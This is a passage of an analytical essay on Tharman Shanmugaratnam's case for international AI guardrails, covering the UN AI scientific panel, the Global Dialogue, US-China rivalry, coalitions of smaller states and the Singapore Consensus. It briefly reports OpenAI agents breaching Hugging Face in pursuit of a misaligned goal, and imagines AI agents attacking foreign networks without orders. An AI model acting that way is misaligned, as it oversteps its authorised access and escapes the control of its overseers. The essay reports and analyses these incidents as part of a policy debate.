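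The precedents are weaker evidence for Tharman's case because most of the cooperation he admires followed a disaster or a serious scare, whereas he wants governments to act on AI before the worst has happened. The Financial Stability Board came after a financial crash and the Pandemic Fund after Covid-19. Washington and Moscow installed their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments have sometimes acted in advance, as with the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, but no great power was giving up much that it wanted. The record therefore shows that rivals can cooperate in advance when they have little to give up, but not that they will do so for a technology on which they expect their future wealth and power to depend.

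### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

To act before a disaster, governments need some other reason to agree on the danger. Tharman's model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. In the IMF lecture he called for an AI equivalent, in which independent scientists would track AI and advise governments on its opportunities and risks. The UN General Assembly had by then agreed to create such a panel but had not appointed its 40 members.

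The UN General Assembly appointed the artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach". China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, Newsday reported. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has therefore rejected the body meant to give all governments the same facts.

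The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has still worked quickly, publishing its first findings on 1 July 2026. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed. Tharman had said nearly the same at the IMF. The possible lack of timely evidence complicates the comparison with the IPCC, because climate scientists can project from measured warming and well-understood physics. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

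In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The warning supports Tharman's argument from mutual security, and the scientists who made it had a real incident to examine.

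Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The process is slow, but a government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science later. The AI panel needs no such approval, so it was able to publish its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. However, no government has endorsed its conclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes the balance between scientific freedom and political legitimacy as fragile, and warns that scientific bodies decline when they lose it. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess the autonomous warfare on Tharman's list.

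Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written consultations beforehand, while most other groups ranked safety first.

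These priorities conflict less than they seem to when everyone's safety depends on the weakest participant. A country that cannot investigate a cyberattack or test a model endangers its neighbours as well as itself. But training officials in poorer countries does not slow a careless developer in a rich one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced in Geneva that he would propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. If contributions are voluntary, the fund may raise too little, as the Pandemic Fund has.

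Singapore's government supports both bodies. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) welcomed the panel in February and said that countries already largely agree on principles such as transparency and fairness. In her view, the hard part is putting them into practice, which requires standard ways of evaluating AI that work under different countries' rules.

The Dialogue has not got that far. The UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the 18-page summary that the co-chairs published in September: AI holds promise for development, countries have very unequal capacity to use it, human rights and especially children need protection, and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The last is Tharman's premise, and it is useful to have it in a UN document, but none of the four would oblige a developer to do anything.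 The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the forum's main strength, its inclusion of every country, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their predecessors reported that countries still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third meeting.

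## US–China rivalry and the coalitions he proposes

Nearly every guardrail Tharman wants depends on the governments of the United States and China, which distrust each other. In the IMF lecture, he called their relations "the most worrying faultline in international affairs" and spent longer on them than on AI safety. Six days before the lecture, China had announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, metals that makers of chips, motors and missiles need.

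### China will advance either way

Tharman said America has the most innovative companies, the deepest capital markets and a significant overall lead in technology. China trails in developing AI models, but it is putting AI to use across its industries faster, and its huge expansion of solar power will help it supply the electricity. He thinks American controls may slow China down and could preserve the US lead in the most advanced chips for some time. But China is investing in every stage of chip production, and he expects its chips to keep improving.

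If Tharman is right, American policy has more influence over how China advances than over whether it does. He said China could plausibly either remain interdependent with the United States, Europe and other technology powers or rely on itself, and that both outcomes involved risks. In the abridged text he published ten days later, he described China in the second outcome as "constrained to advancing through self-reliance". That wording appears to put more of the responsibility on Washington.

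He fears decoupling, the separation of the two economies into distinct systems of technology, supply, finance and data, with each country running its own complete AI ecosystem. He does not explain why this would make AI itself more dangerous, but there are good reasons to think it would. Researchers in separate systems would have fewer chances to learn from each other's accidents, and each government would find it easier to assume the worst about work it could not see. Each would also have less to withhold if the other behaved recklessly. But two separate systems would share fewer flaws, so a single bug would be less likely to disable hospitals in both countries. Interdependence also gives each side a weapon, as the recent rare earth controls showed. Tharman accepts this, and says both sides would have to manage their interdependence actively.

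His model for doing so comes from ecology. The most dynamic places in nature, he said, are ecotones, the edges where ecosystems such as forest and grassland meet. Species from both sides mix there, and hybrids flourish. Tharman sees the United States as a system rooted in markets, with venture capital and an openness to foreign talent, and China as one that combines state planning with even more intense competition between firms. He thinks the two could produce the world's most important breakthroughs where they meet, through joint ventures, technology transfers and academic exchanges. He also wants smaller countries to take part, as intermediaries and research partners.

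The analogy understates the harm that edges can do. A forest's edge also lets in drying winds and invasive species, and some animals can live only in the interior. Similarly, governments worry that a joint laboratory could pass on technology with military uses. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes an interdependence that both powers have weaponized and that blurs the line between civilian and military technology.

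The bigger problem is that Tharman was explaining how the two countries could innovate faster. Faster innovation would be welcome in batteries and medicines, but if it also produced more capable AI sooner, governments would have less time to make that AI safe. Cooperation on safety needs a separate argument, and he came closer to giving one in Davos three months later.

### Several AI races

In his January 2026 interview with Bremmer, Tharman said that companies and governments should stop thinking about who will "win the AI race", because there are several races. These include advancing foundational research, applying AI in fields such as health care and robotics, and persuading other countries to adopt one's standards and AI "stack", meaning the chips, models and applications that work together. He thought it very unlikely that either the US or China would win them all. He argued that the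 two could therefore "rule out the worst" while they "compete over the best".

The number of races affects how much danger a government will accept. Suppose that winning a single AI race is worth 100 to each power, and that haste raises a power's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Haste is then worth 10. If the same prize is divided equally among five races and haste helps in only one of them, it is worth 2. If haste also carries an expected loss of 5, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Tharman would want leaders to think of many races.

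Tharman's argument fails if winning the race in foundational research also means winning the others. A developer whose AI did most of its research might be able to turn a lead in models into a lead in robotics, medicine and weapons within months. For now the evidence supports Tharman, because China is behind in models but ahead in spreading AI through its industries. It is much less certain that a country could be behind in one and ahead in the other if AI could itself do the work of putting AI to use in industry.

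In Davos, he named three dangers that both powers have an interest in ruling out: AI in control of nuclear weapons, runaway misinformation, and cyber warfare by non-state actors. He also wanted them to cooperate on some of AI's benefits, such as by spreading drug discovery tools cheaply around the world. Lim and Iau report in *At Davos, Singapore's Tharman calls for US-China rivalry to 'benefit' world* that he said rivalry could drive global progress, but only if both powers held back in sensitive areas such as nuclear technology and AI.

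### How a coalition would make rules

Tharman does not want other countries to wait for the US and China to agree. The coalitions of the willing he described in May 2025 would bring together governments, scientists, companies and civil society organisations. At the IMF he said science should also guide them. In Davos he said he expected the new multilateralism to be "multiple and organised by domain", so a country might join one group on health and another on AI.

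In an October 2026 lecture at the Stockholm School of Economics, Tharman called the states that would start these groups "bridge powers". *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?* (Tharman, 2026), an abridged text of the lecture, calls for bridge powers that can connect regions, preserve the supply chains that include both the United States and China, and build coalitions. He counts guardrails for AI among the challenges that the world now lacks the capacity to meet collectively, but he cites no coalition on AI safety. His examples of successful bridge-building come from trade, the environment and health, and include Sweden's work on the health of the planet and Ghana's coalition for reforming global health.

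He has also said much less about what members would have to do than about why they should join. They would agree on guardrails against the worst harms and on common or equivalent standards, but he has not set out how they would check each other's compliance or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

Tharman takes his model of how a coalition's rules spread from trade, where he calls it "pathfinder multilateralism". A group of countries adopts rules compatible with the existing system, and the rest follow later. His main example is the digital commerce rules that 91 WTO members, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore, agreed on. The example also shows how such an effort can stall, because the United States did not support the text the group settled on in July 2024, and a single objecting member can keep such an agreement out of the WTO's rulebook. Tharman wants the WTO to change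 its consensus rule, which he called a recipe for paralysis.

A more encouraging example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore initiated and signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020, leaving it open to other countries. South Korea has since joined, and China applied in 2021, so a very small coalition can attract a great power. But under the agreement's article on AI, members only have to try to promote ethical governance frameworks, and China might have been less interested in joining if the rule had been more demanding.

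A coalition can also influence outsiders if it controls something they want. Tharman told Bremmer that Europe has leverage because it is a major market for AI. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 15% of its worldwide earnings. The developer will leave the coalition's market if that market supplies only 10% of those earnings, but will take the test to stay if it supplies 25%.

The European Union has put this into practice. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models there, wherever they are based, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, but Meta refused. This is probably the best evidence that countries outside the two great powers can bind leading developers to some extent. It does not show that they can bind the American or Chinese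 government, since neither needs Europe's permission to build a model for its own use.

Dependence can also weaken a coalition, because a government whose hospitals run on American models will hesitate to shut them out. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. Choosing between suppliers is a more modest aim than getting them to accept limits. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* goes further and argues that building international safety frameworks now falls to middle powers, including European countries, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia. It adds that they must work closely with the Silicon Valley companies that dominate their technology.

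### "That is true, for now, yes"

In Davos, Tharman said that the vast majority of countries believe in international law, open markets and cooperation on problems such as the new risks of AI. Bremmer objected that this was the majority, "but not the most powerful", and Tharman answered, "That is true, for now, yes."

He gave several reasons for going ahead anyway. Disorder has ended other countries' inertia, and they are forming coalitions that nobody would have expected five years earlier. He agreed with Bremmer that the trade deal between the European Union and Mercosur, a South American bloc, was a good example. The two sides had negotiated for decades, and he said the deal moved very quickly after 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Tharman also said that the more vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails, and that "the major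 powers eventually come on board".

The trade deal is weak evidence that a similar coalition would work for AI. Its members benefit straight away, whatever the United States does, because Brazil can sell more beef to Europe and Europe can sell more cars to Brazil. Members of an AI safety coalition gain much less if the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe are outside it.

His point about vulnerable countries has some precedent. Small island states campaigned for years to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 every major power accepted that figure as a goal to pursue. The major powers did not cut their emissions fast enough to meet it. A coalition of small countries can evidently get a standard into a treaty, but getting great powers to meet it is harder.

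Tharman wrote in October 2025 that the United States and China both "must be at the table", and he does not claim that coalitions can replace them. In Stockholm a year later, he said that no world order is possible without integral roles for both, partly because they have the overwhelming share of the world's AI computing power. He also said that growing suspicion, conflict and a slow descent into divided blocs are more likely than not. The case for coalitions is therefore mostly that they prepare for a later agreement. Governments that suddenly want one, perhaps after an accident, can reach it much sooner if someone has already tested the standards and drafted the text.

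### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

Tharman's favourite example of preparation is a meeting of scientists. In April 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, was held in Asia for the first time, in Singapore. Tharman said about 2,000 people came from the United States and about 2,000 from China. Singapore also brought together about 100 leading AI scientists, including many Americans and Chinese, to work out joint priorities for safety research.

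They published the result as the Singapore Consensus. It sorts the research into assessing AI risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling those systems once they are in use, for instance by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also identifies areas of mutual interest, where even competitors have reason to share what they learn.

When Bremmer asked whether Beijing or Washington had pushed back, Tharman said "Not at all". Neither had much reason to object, since a list of research priorities requires nothing of either government and delays no company's model. The meeting was still worth holding because, if the two powers ever want a common safety test, they will need scientists on both sides who already agree on what to measure.

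The two governments have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tharman slightly overstated this at the IMF when he said both powers had already agreed "with this", meaning the Dutch-backed commission's call for binding restrictions. They had agreed on the principle, but neither had accepted a binding rule.

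Trump and Xi took another small step at their summit on 24 September 2026. They agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents that affect national security, such as cyberattacks carried out with AI, according to Vagerstam's essay *Har Sverige någon chans att hänga med i AI-utvecklingen?* (2026) in the Swedish magazine Parabol. They also agreed to start work on a channel for military crises and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Vagerstam writes that the main conflicts between them remain.

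A hotline could prevent an unintended war, one of the disasters Tharman worries about, though it does not limit what either country may build. A government whose AI agents had attacked a foreign network without orders could say so before the other side retaliated. The agreement fits his prediction that the two powers would remain rivals and still cooperate against the worst dangers. It is not evidence for his coalitions, because the two leaders reached it between themselves, as Biden and Xi had done on nuclear weapons.

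American developers have also accused Chinese rivals of copying their models. OpenAI, for example, has accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a kind of interdependence that OpenAI did not choose. It also makes restraint harder to argue for in Washington, because a leader who thinks rivals will copy any advance has more reason to restrict access and less reason to share safety research that might reveal how a model works.

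### Two rival groupings and a proposed convention

Each power is also building its own group of partners. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The United States launched Pax Silica that December to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Vagerstam describes the two as parallel AI ecosystems. He says the United States wants to tie AI safety to supply chains and allies, while China offers alternative safety frameworks in which it sets the norms.

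This looks much like the decoupling Tharman warned about, and his own country is part of it. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, along with Japan and South Korea, whose companies make chips, materials and equipment that the AI industry depends on. Those countries would have more leverage over the leading developers than most members of a neutral coalition, but may be reluctant to use it against the United States from inside an American grouping. Singapore can still host Chinese scientists, but it will find it harder to persuade Beijing that it is neutral on chips.

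Some smaller states are working outside both groupings. Finland and Norway led a declaration in September 2026. On 19 October, Singapore and Sweden signed a joint declaration on strategic technologies, with Tharman and King Carl XVI Gustaf as witnesses, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore, Sweden sign strategic pact covering AI, cybersecurity, quantum tech and 6G* (2026). In Stockholm that day, Tharman said like-minded countries "must join-up our capabilities" (AsiaOne, *Like-minded countries must join capabilities, work closely on shared challenges*, 2026). The pact is mainly about competitiveness and developing technology together, and neither country is a leading developer of frontier models.

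Singapore's government has also tried to involve all countries through the UN. In September, Balakrishnan asked countries to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would probably begin with very little detail. A framework convention usually sets out aims, meetings and institutions, and leaves the more demanding obligations to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, came two years after a framework convention on the ozone layer. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a world governed by rules is far better for countries of any size than one governed by crude power, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

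His coalition approach starts with a few countries and fairly specific rules and then adds members, whereas Tharman's framework convention starts with nearly everyone and then adds rules. The two could be combined if a group of willing countries wrote a strict protocol under a loose convention and left it open for others to sign. In October Balakrishnan also called for a compact on norms and guardrails that would include technology companies, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026). This is close to the membership Tharman had in mind, but Balakrishnan was speaking for the government, and nothing in the record shows that he took the idea from the President.

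None of these initiatives has led either great power to accept a limit on its own frontier AI that it did not already want. Most are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell what they could achieve with more time or after a serious accident. The G20 may offer an earlier test, because both powers are members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs American and Chinese support. The G20 works by consensus, so either power could block a text it disliked.
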